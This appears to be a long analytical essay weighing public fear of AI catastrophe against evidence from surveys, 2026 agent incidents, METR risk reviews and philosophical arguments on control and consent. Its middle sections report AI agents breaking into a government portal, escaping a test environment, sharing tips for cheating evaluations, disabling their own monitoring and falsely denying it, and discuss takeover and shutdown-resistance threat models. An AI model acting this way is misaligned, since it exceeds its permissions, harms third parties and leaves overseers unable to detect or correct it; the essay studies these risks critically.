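The question gave people little reason to consider probability, so this result may not show probability neglect. In a companion paper that used the same scales, people rated how positive or negative a development would be "should it come true". Someone can sensibly think that a meteor strike would be terrible and also that it won't happen. The 96 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because "useful" and "positive" are close in meaning and people rated both in the same few seconds.

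A better test of probability neglect is whether people saw more risk in the developments they thought were more likely. Across the statements, the correlation was 0.15 and not statistically significant. But the list includes both hopes and threats, and there is no reason a medical advance should seem riskier because it is more likely. When Brauner and colleagues compared people instead of statements, those who expected more of the developments to happen saw somewhat more risk in AI (a correlation of 0.21). Probability neglect may well be part of public fear of AI, but this survey isn't good evidence of it.

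The companion paper, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), compares 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. In their overall evaluations, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much. These exact weights are probably not reliable, since respondents in the German survey of the public gave risk about seven-tenths as much weight as benefit.

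In this comparison, the experts expected more from AI and were less worried, which is evidence against the simple explanation that people fear AI because they overestimate what it can do. The experts may be less worried because they understand the technology better, or because they already liked AI when they chose to work on it. The averages also hide the disagreement among experts about catastrophe.

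### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics object that fear of extinction takes attention away from present harms. The researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued along these lines in *Scientific American* in 2023, as did a *Nature* editorial the same year. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If these critics are right, people who read about extinction should end up less worried about biased algorithms or job losses.

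In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how reading about AI affects people's views of its risks. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

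A few minutes of reading the extinction headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't make people think AI less capable of causing present harms, and in the first experiment that rating rose by 0.18. In the third experiment, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

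In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, so the earlier result may have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction.

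In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and cites the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But Hanna, Bender and *Nature*'s editors were writing about public debate, where newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited. A participant in an experiment can give every danger a high rating without having to choose between them. The questionnaire also asked everybody about present harms directly, which would bring those harms back to mind even if the headlines had pushed them out.

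The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or jobs, at least in the first few minutes afterward. To find out whether talk of extinction has diverted money or lawmaking from present harms, researchers would need to examine budgets and legislative records.

### Before and after a talk

A full argument might have more effect than a brief headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, was also the speaker. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments.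 The audience then asked questions.

Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording is unusually close to what people mean by AI catastrophe, and it makes permanence explicit. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out intervention by regulators and probably raised the estimates.

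People chose from seven ranges, and the median estimate among the 89 who answered both times moved up by one range, from 50 to 70 per cent. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (61 per cent) didn't change their answer, while 29 people raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down |
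|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups familiar with the case for doom may already have taken its arguments into account, in which case one more talk should change little. The results therefore don't establish that the case impresses only people who haven't heard it before. Estimates fell for only two experts, who made up 20 per cent of the expert group.

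The figures are not a reliable estimate of public opinion, because the respondents had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Before it began, their median estimate was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. There was no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares accept that some people may have felt social pressure to raise their answers after the talk.

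Those who did change their views may have been persuaded by good arguments or by a confident speaker in a sympathetic room. An experimenter could test this by having the same speaker give a sound argument to one audience and a flawed one to another. If both audiences became equally worried, the quality of the argument wasn't what persuaded them.

### Fear and the features people see in AI

A fear tracks a feature of AI only if the feature influences what people believe about AI and that belief influences how afraid they are. Surveys can provide some evidence about the link between belief and fear, because researchers can ask about both.

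Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, studied perceptions of generative AI using the dread scales that Slovic and his colleagues developed. They asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards from 1 to 7. Five scales measured dread: whether the harm was controllable, how many people were exposed, whether the risk was common or terrifying, whether it could kill, and whether people took it on voluntarily. Four more measured how new and unknown the hazard was.

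| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar of the seven hazards. Its dread score was in the middle of the group and slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and the workers rated only browsing the web as less risky. Those who gave it higher dread scores tended to think it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), while how unfamiliar they found it made almost no difference. That fits the idea that perceived risk depends on the features people judge a hazard to have rather than on mere strangeness. But Carbone and colleagues averaged the five dread scales, so we can't tell which feature was responsible. They also defined generative AI for the workers as software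 such as ChatGPT that produces text and images, so nobody was rating a future system that might escape control.

Four of the five components of the study's dread score are judgements about the hazard, and only the choice between "common" and "terrifying" is about how it feels. The score therefore isn't a measure of emotion, and a calm person could give AI a high score by judging that it affects many people who never chose it.

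*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much each job requires eight traits, including warmth, fairness and intelligence, and how much of each trait AI could have at its full potential. They then rated their fear of AI in each job from 0 to 100. Dong and colleagues predicted that people would be more afraid where AI fell short of what the job needed.

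The prediction was correct, but the effect was tiny for individuals. Fear was about one point lower for each trait on which AI met the requirement, so a match on all eight would lower it by only about eight points. The number of matching traits explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in fear. When Dong and colleagues averaged the answers by country and job, it explained 40 per cent. Averaging over 500 people removes most of the differences between individuals and leaves a clearer pattern, but it does little to explain why any one person is afraid. China, Japan and Turkey, the three least fearful countries, didn't follow the pattern at all.

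Fear of AI judges is the most interesting exception. It ranked first or second in all 20 countries and was well above what the missing traits predicted. The German respondents likewise gave AI that "administers justice" one of the highest risk scores of all 71 statements, above AI that destroys humanity. Dong and colleagues don't know why the fear is higher than predicted. People may partly fear having decisions imposed on them without their consent, since a judge has power over people who never agreed to be in court, but nobody has tested this.

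Fear of an AI judge is also very different from fear of extinction. Dong and colleagues warn that asking people how afraid they are may have raised the levels of fear they reported, and the study didn't control for worries about job losses or privacy. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since someone who already dislikes the idea of an AI doctor may rate AI as cold for that reason.

In these studies, people distinguish between AI scenarios, and their fear varies somewhat with the features they see in them. The connection is moderate at best and very weak in the largest study. A direct test would describe the same AI system to everyone and change one feature at a time, such as whether its operators can switch it off, whether anyone could repair the damage, or whether the people at risk had agreed to it. None of these studies did that. Hoes and Gilardi changed the headlines that people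 read, and the Harvard survey followed a single talk. Even a strong effect in such a test would show only that people's fear is consistent with their beliefs about AI, and those beliefs could still be wrong.

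## Checking whether advanced AI is uncontrollable and its failures irreversible

Fear of AI catastrophe rests partly on the beliefs that people can't control advanced AI and that they couldn't undo its failures. Each belief covers several claims, some with much stronger evidence than others.

People can lose control of an AI system in three ways. It may do something they didn't intend, they may find a fault they can't fix, or it may keep acting after they try to shut it down. A system that does something unintended is much less dangerous if people can still stop it.

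Harm can be irreversible to different degrees. Extinction would be completely irreversible. People might instead survive but permanently lose control of important decisions to AI systems. A milder possibility is that people come to depend on AI so much that they could give it up only with great hardship. Such dependence isn't itself an AI catastrophe, but it could make people reluctant to use a working off switch.

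### What AI agents did in 2026

In mid-2026, an OpenAI research team assigned an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to research public spending on medicines. When the agent couldn't get some of the information from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it broke in and opened files that weren't public. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was more concerned that nobody had asked the agent to break in. ABC News dates the breach to 18 July, but *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) dates it to June. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems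 may also have been affected.

During an internal test, OpenAI models left their restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and four other platforms. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists disruption and stolen data among the results. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in the company's evaluations. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

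Failures of direction are therefore real. But the Medicare agent was still working on the question its operators had given it, and the agents on the wiki were trying to do well in tests. They used means that nobody had approved, which is different from having an aim of their own, such as gaining power over people. We also can't tell from the 19 cases how often agents misbehave, because we don't know how many tasks they completed without trouble or how many incidents nobody found.

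Whether failures can be corrected is harder to judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training after the incidents to improve safety. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but they may not know whether the retraining worked. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model that scores well on a safety test may have become safer, or it may just have learned to do well on such tests.

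Agents have also interfered with the tools developers use to find faults. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause could be harmless persistence with a task but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Even if the cause was harmless, weakened monitoring can keep developers from learning about faults.

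None of these reports describes an agent that people tried to shut down and couldn't. More often, nobody knew there was anything to stop. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August, while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a general mailbox. At least seven weeks had passed since the breach, and Australia's security agencies hadn't noticed it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that in another case OpenAI didn't notice for a week, according to people familiar with the matter.

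The idea that people could be unable to stop an AI system is still mostly an inference about future systems. It could happen if a system hid what it was doing, or ran copies of itself on computers that its developers didn't control. Researchers take the second possibility seriously enough to look for it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of "rogue deployment", meaning AI agents that run without their developers' knowledge or permission. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how dangerous AI systems are, published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

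### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) put the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) at "very low, but not fully negligible". A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating had risen to "low" by August 2026, and that Anthropic had failed to notice a gap in one of its automated safety filters for eleven months.

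METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

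The reason a model is rated safe matters more than the rating. A model might be safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe, because it has no tendency to, or because people would catch it in time. Safety that depends on inability lasts only until someone builds a more capable model. If good training or good monitoring had been the main reason, there would be more hope that the next model would be safe too, though someone would still have to check.

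Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on an internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. An outside reviewer who relies on a company's account may miss problems that the company missed. The reviewers here were more critical than the company, so there is little sign that the veto softened their conclusions.

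Capabilities are also growing faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data but warns that much of the evidence can be interpreted in several ways. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

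On the same day, METR released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If people are safe mainly because the models' abilities are limited, faster progress leaves less time to find other safeguards.

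### Which harms people could undo

Australia recovered from the Medicare breach fairly easily. OpenAI told officials which weakness the agent had found, and the government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The information, which Marles called "not particularly sensitive", is now public anyway. The data theft in the Hugging Face incident is harder to reverse, since nobody can be sure of destroying every copy of a stolen file. But the harm is limited, and the affected platforms can keep operating.

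No incident in 2026 came close to causing extinction or a permanent loss of human authority, and people used their authority to respond. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered an urgent review of how the country handles AI-related cyber incidents, and the review will examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The companies slowed some of their training. Predictions of either outcome are therefore inferences about systems that don't exist yet.

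Some developers take those inferences seriously enough to plan for them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, and concludes that the company's safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from either when the models' misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown very unlikely in its present models, but thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists.

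There is more present evidence for dependence. If Anthropic stopped using AI in its research, it would probably lose much of the speed that METR measured, while its competitors kept theirs. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that this kind of competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. Such a company can still switch its systems off, but it has a strong reason not to. An agreement that bound all the competitors would weaken that reason, so this kind of dependence is reversible, at least for now.

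### The case that the danger is speculative

Many academics think the idea of losing control of AI rests on weak arguments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) support this view in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the peer-reviewed literature. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates and papers that didn't focus on the subject, which left 81, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

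Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient, and often assumed that this would happen without explaining how. Many papers also gave probabilities. One proposed that language agents could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 per cent, and another put the chance of human-level AI within the next few years at 5 per cent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesses look like measurements. They also found that hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which AI development depends.

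One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that AI can improve itself at an ever-increasing rate. He points out that research tends to become less productive as the easy discoveries run out, and that chip makers are running into physical limits. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the catastrophes in this literature are mostly "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. They want policymakers to focus on how people build, own and use AI today.

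Their criticism of consciousness is fair, but it doesn't affect the strongest argument for worrying about control. The Medicare agent didn't need to be conscious to break into a portal. An AI system can be dangerous if it pursues an aim effectively and people can't stop it, whether or not it has experiences.

The point about material limits is more important, because a shortage of chips or power could delay dangerous systems for years. METR's results so far count against the slowdown Thorstad expects, though they come from one organization and cover well-specified tasks. Progress could still slow later. Thorstad also mainly argues against an extreme claim, that machines will exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed mice. People might lose control of a much less capable system, particularly if it were very good at something like hacking.

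Showing that the arguments in 81 papers are weak doesn't show that their predictions are wrong. Bareis and colleagues accept that such futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible, and this also applies to their own verdict. They searched before the incidents of 2026 and excluded the technical reports in which companies and evaluators publish most of their evidence. They acknowledge that the two databases they used don't contain every scientific view. An updated review that included those reports would be a better test of whether the danger is still speculative.

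Yann LeCun argues more directly that people can recover from AI failures. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning, he expects advanced AI to arrive gradually, so that developers can improve its safety as they go. He says new technologies have always provoked countermeasures, and he expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by hostile AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. He also thinks that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, which should prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead, and that many well-behaved systems could contain the damage from a bad one.

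Some of what LeCun would expect happened in 2026. The incidents were small enough to recover from, and people learned from them before a major failure occurred. OpenAI introduced a new framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, and Albanese said the Medicare breach would inform new legislation on AI standards.

Other parts of LeCun's argument look weaker. A countermeasure can't begin until someone notices the problem, and in the Medicare case that took weeks. His claim that breakthroughs spread quickly fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that it redacted METR's assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Progress has been gradual so far, but Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

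LeCun's argument holds only if progress is slow compared with the time people take to respond. If developers need six months to understand and fix a new kind of failure, steady progress that produces a new kind every three months is still too fast.

### Learning from failure when the last one is final

Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. He compares the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. To succeed, people would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while it modified itself and malicious people tried to misuse it. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but Yampolskiy says such proofs never provide complete certainty, especially for a system that can change its own code.

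He is probably right that a permanent guarantee is impossible, but nobody can guarantee that a dam will stand forever either, and people still live below dams. The more important questions are how likely an unrecoverable failure is each year and whether that likelihood falls as people learn. The table uses invented figures to show how much difference these make over a century, and it treats each year as independent.

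| Chance of an unrecoverable failure | Chance of at least one in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% |
| 0.01% every year | 1% |
| 1% in the first year, then half the previous year's figure | 2% |

The first row supports Yampolskiy, because even a small risk becomes a large one if people keep taking it. The third row supports LeCun, because the total risk stays small if people make AI safer quickly enough. Both rows start with the same 1 per cent risk, so two people could agree about how dangerous AI is this year and reach opposite conclusions about the century.

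Yampolskiy is also right that people get no second chance after an extinction, but they may get many chances beforehand to learn from milder failures. How much they learn depends on whether the later failures resemble the earlier ones. Developers can study an agent that breaks into a website and leaves traces, but they would get no such warning from a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic would detect a higher risk are most worrying for that kind of system, since LeCun's argument depends on developers seeing problems while they are still small.

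### Goals that conflict with human ones

Yampolskiy's argument explains why a failure might be permanent, but not why an AI system would harm people in the first place. The usual explanation has two parts, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its ultimate goal, so a highly intelligent system could have a pointless or harmful one.

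The second part is the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that very different goals tend to require some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people to stop them turning it off, or use their bodies as raw material, without any malice. Benton similarly warns that AI systems may soon have drives that differ from their overseers' and abilities that people can't effectively constrain.

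The Medicare breach looks like a mild example of instrumental convergence. An agent with a harmless research task gained access that nobody had given it, because the access was useful for the task. But an agent can take a forbidden shortcut without tending to resist being switched off, and nothing in the accounts of the breach suggests that this one had that tendency.

Optimists often reply that people design AI, whereas evolution gave animals their drives to survive and dominate. This is a good answer to the claim that machines will naturally want to rule, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a system could try to stay switched on simply to finish its task. However, his two theses are about what a system could aim at and what would be useful to it. They don't show that developers will produce a system with a dangerous goal, or that it would pursue the goal without limit. That depends on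 how training works, which researchers have to study directly.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have proposed a helpful way to organise these uncertainties. As Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, explains, they begin by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then consider what could save it. They describe four "survival stories":

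- Technical obstacles prevent AI from becoming powerful enough.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI turns out to have goals that don't threaten humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any dangerous system.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each had a 50 per cent chance of working after the previous ones had failed, the chance of destruction would be about 6 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it would be about 66 per cent. Someone who is very pessimistic about AI therefore has to be pessimistic about all four stories, because a single one that is very likely to work is enough to justify optimism.

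The events of 2026 affect these stories differently. METR's estimate of faster progress makes technical obstacles look less likely to prevent a catastrophe soon. A ban or a deliberate slowdown seems somewhat more likely than before, since Cotra reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now want development to slow. The misbehaving agents are modest evidence against the third story, and the delays in noticing them are stronger evidence against the fourth. None of this rules out any of the stories or justifies giving one a precise probability.

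### Catastrophe without a takeover

The paperclip example illustrates what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, that the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Most arguments and most films about superintelligence assume this hypothesis.

Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that interact and gradually weaken the systems a society relies on, until a further shock produces an irreversible collapse. The disruptions are familiar, such as false information, manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. For example, AI-generated falsehoods might reduce people's trust in their government while automated attacks weaken the banks. A financial crisis that the country would once have survived could then cause its collapse and spread to other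 similarly weakened countries.

On this path, people might be able to direct, correct and stop every individual AI system and still lose control of the outcome. Each company would have its own reasons to keep its systems running, and each disruption would look manageable. Someone who rejects the idea of a sudden takeover can therefore still have reason to fear irreversible harm.

Gradual progress is also less reassuring if the accumulative hypothesis is right. LeCun expects slow change to leave time for countermeasures, but the accumulative path is slow by definition. People could repair each failure without noticing that they were becoming less able to cope with the next one. They would also need to measure the combined effect of the failures.

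The accumulative hypothesis also partly meets an objection from Bareis and colleagues, who complain that writers on existential risk treat AI as an isolated agent and ignore politics, ownership and infrastructure. All three are central to the hypothesis. Both papers give reason to pay attention to many of the same present-day problems, but Kasirzadeh thinks these could lead to an existential catastrophe, while Bareis and colleagues doubt that such catastrophes deserve priority.

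The accumulative hypothesis also has a weak point, its claim that nobody could recover. Societies can rebuild even after a collapse that lasts for decades. Kasirzadeh describes how damage might build up and spread, but leaves locating the critical thresholds to other research. Without a threshold, it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis, since almost any bad news about AI could be one more step towards collapse. People might be unable to rebuild after a failure if they had become so dependent on AI that they had lost the skills and institutions needed to run essential services without it. This possibility should be investigated, but the incidents of 2026 don't provide evidence of it.

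### Fear of present systems and fear of later ones

Someone who fears today's AI agents has good evidence that the agents sometimes do things nobody intended and that their developers can take weeks to find out. This fear tracks a real feature if it would weaken as incidents became rarer and companies caught them sooner. Expecting a current model to end humanity goes beyond the evidence. METR severely criticized Anthropic's methods but still thought the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

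Later systems don't exist yet, so fear of them can't be a response to their behaviour. But it can track evidence about what they will probably be like, including how fast capabilities are growing, how well developers can detect hidden misbehaviour, and how hard it is becoming to do without AI. The 2026 findings on capability growth and detection gave people reason to worry more. The responses to the incidents gave them reason to worry somewhat less, because governments and companies could still act.

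Two people who fear future AI equally may therefore differ in how well their fear tracks the danger. One would relax if progress stalled for several years, or if evaluators found they could reliably catch a model hiding its abilities, while the other would be just as afraid whatever the evaluators found. It would help to ask either of them how they would feel if METR again judged the risk low, but this time because the safeguards worked and not because the models were too weak to do much harm.

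## Checking whether AI risk is imposed without consent

A mountaineer who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on a climb wrongs nobody, but a factory owner who secretly exposes a neighbour to the same chance of death wrongs the neighbour, even if no harm comes of it. People who object that nobody asked them about AI have the same complaint as the neighbour. To check that complaint, we need to know who decided to take the risk and whether anybody else had a say.

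### Chosen and imposed risks

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, collects the main ways philosophers explain the difference: how great the harm could be, whether the people exposed consent, who makes the decision, and whether those in danger are also the ones who might benefit. He imagines an old hermit, with no family or friends, who swims for pleasure although he might drown. The hermit decides for himself, and both the danger and the enjoyment are his. It is much worse to risk somebody else's life to get rich.

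Imposing a risk isn't always wrong. Knutsson thinks it is right to drive a badly injured person to hospital a little faster than usual, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, but unjustifiable to drive the same way just to intensify someone's pleasure. Much of the argument about AI is over whether its risks are more like those taken to help someone in serious need or those taken just for added pleasure.

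Unlike Knutsson's fortune hunter, the leaders of AI companies would themselves die in an AI catastrophe. That makes the risk less one-sided, but it doesn't mean that the other people exposed to it have consented.

### The taxi driver and the developer

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi carrying you and your two closest relatives towards a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping it. You would refuse, because jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

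Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5. Altman too had to weigh a benefit against a small chance of disaster, but in his case nobody had a reliable estimate of that chance. The stakes were also far higher, because the product could help millions of people but a disaster could take eight billion lives. And unlike the driver, who asked his passengers, Altman had asked few or none of the people he might be putting at risk.

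Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The third clearly does. The second is more debatable, because the possible benefits of AI are also much greater than the five minutes the driver would save. Whether the first does depends on who has the burden of proof, and Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before a release. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 without a catastrophe, but that doesn't show the risk was acceptable, because a driver who jumps the bridge and lands safely has still gambled with his passengers' lives.

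### A veto for everyone

Medicine has the strictest rules about consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, under which the voluntary consent of a research subject is "absolutely essential". If AI development is an experiment on humanity, it might seem that the same rule should apply.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has shown why the rule is hard to apply to large projects. As Häggström explains, if everyone affected by a project can veto it, one objector is enough to stop a power station or a railway, and most technological progress ends. Without a veto, some people will bear a risk they refused. Hansson thinks calling this informed consent would be wrong, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

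Häggström accepts that individual informed consent fits large engineering projects badly, but he still thinks AI companies need democratically legitimate collective consent. He thinks so partly because of the risk of extinction, and partly because he expects even a successful AI programme to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. Getting such consent would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

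This is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't fully resolve Hansson's dilemma. If 60 per cent of humanity voted to take the risk, the other 40 per cent would still bear it against their will. Outvoted minorities usually accept losing partly because they can campaign to reverse the result. Nobody can reverse an extinction, so a majority vote justifies less here than it does for a tax or a motorway. Young children couldn't vote, although they have the most years to lose.

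### The Faust parameter

Before people can consent to a risk, they need some idea of how much risk they would accept. *Should GPT exist?*, written in 2023 by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson while he was working on safety at OpenAI, defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 per cent. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk someone would accept in return for continued AI development.

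Some readers took the 2 per cent as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that he had meant only the risk he would tolerate. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, which also came to about 2 per cent. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

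Other people's figures are very different. The newsletter Faster, Please! reports an economic analysis in which people with the level of risk aversion that research suggests would accept an extinction risk only below 1 in 100,000. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. These figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what people value and how much they dislike risk. A company that chooses a figure by itself is therefore making a value judgement for everyone else.

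Applying the figure to one release at a time also ignores how the risk accumulates. Häggström points out that if 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from OpenAI's competitors. After a few dozen releases, he warns, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ.

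| Releases | Chance that at least one causes extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

The total risk passes one half at the 35th release. For it to stay at 2 per cent over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent.

The calculation depends on the risks of each release being independent, and they may not be. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the whole approach to building AI is deadly, in which case the first release kills everyone, and a 98 per cent chance that it is harmless. The total risk then stays at 2 per cent however many models the companies release. But later models will be more capable, so the risk per release could rise. Either way, Häggström's warning holds as a point about consent, because people who agree to one 2 per cent gamble haven't agreed to 35 of them.

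### Benefits, customers and governments

Defenders of AI development can reply that people are in danger without it too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 more years to live without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it arrives safely and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everybody at once is below about 97 per cent, since even a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

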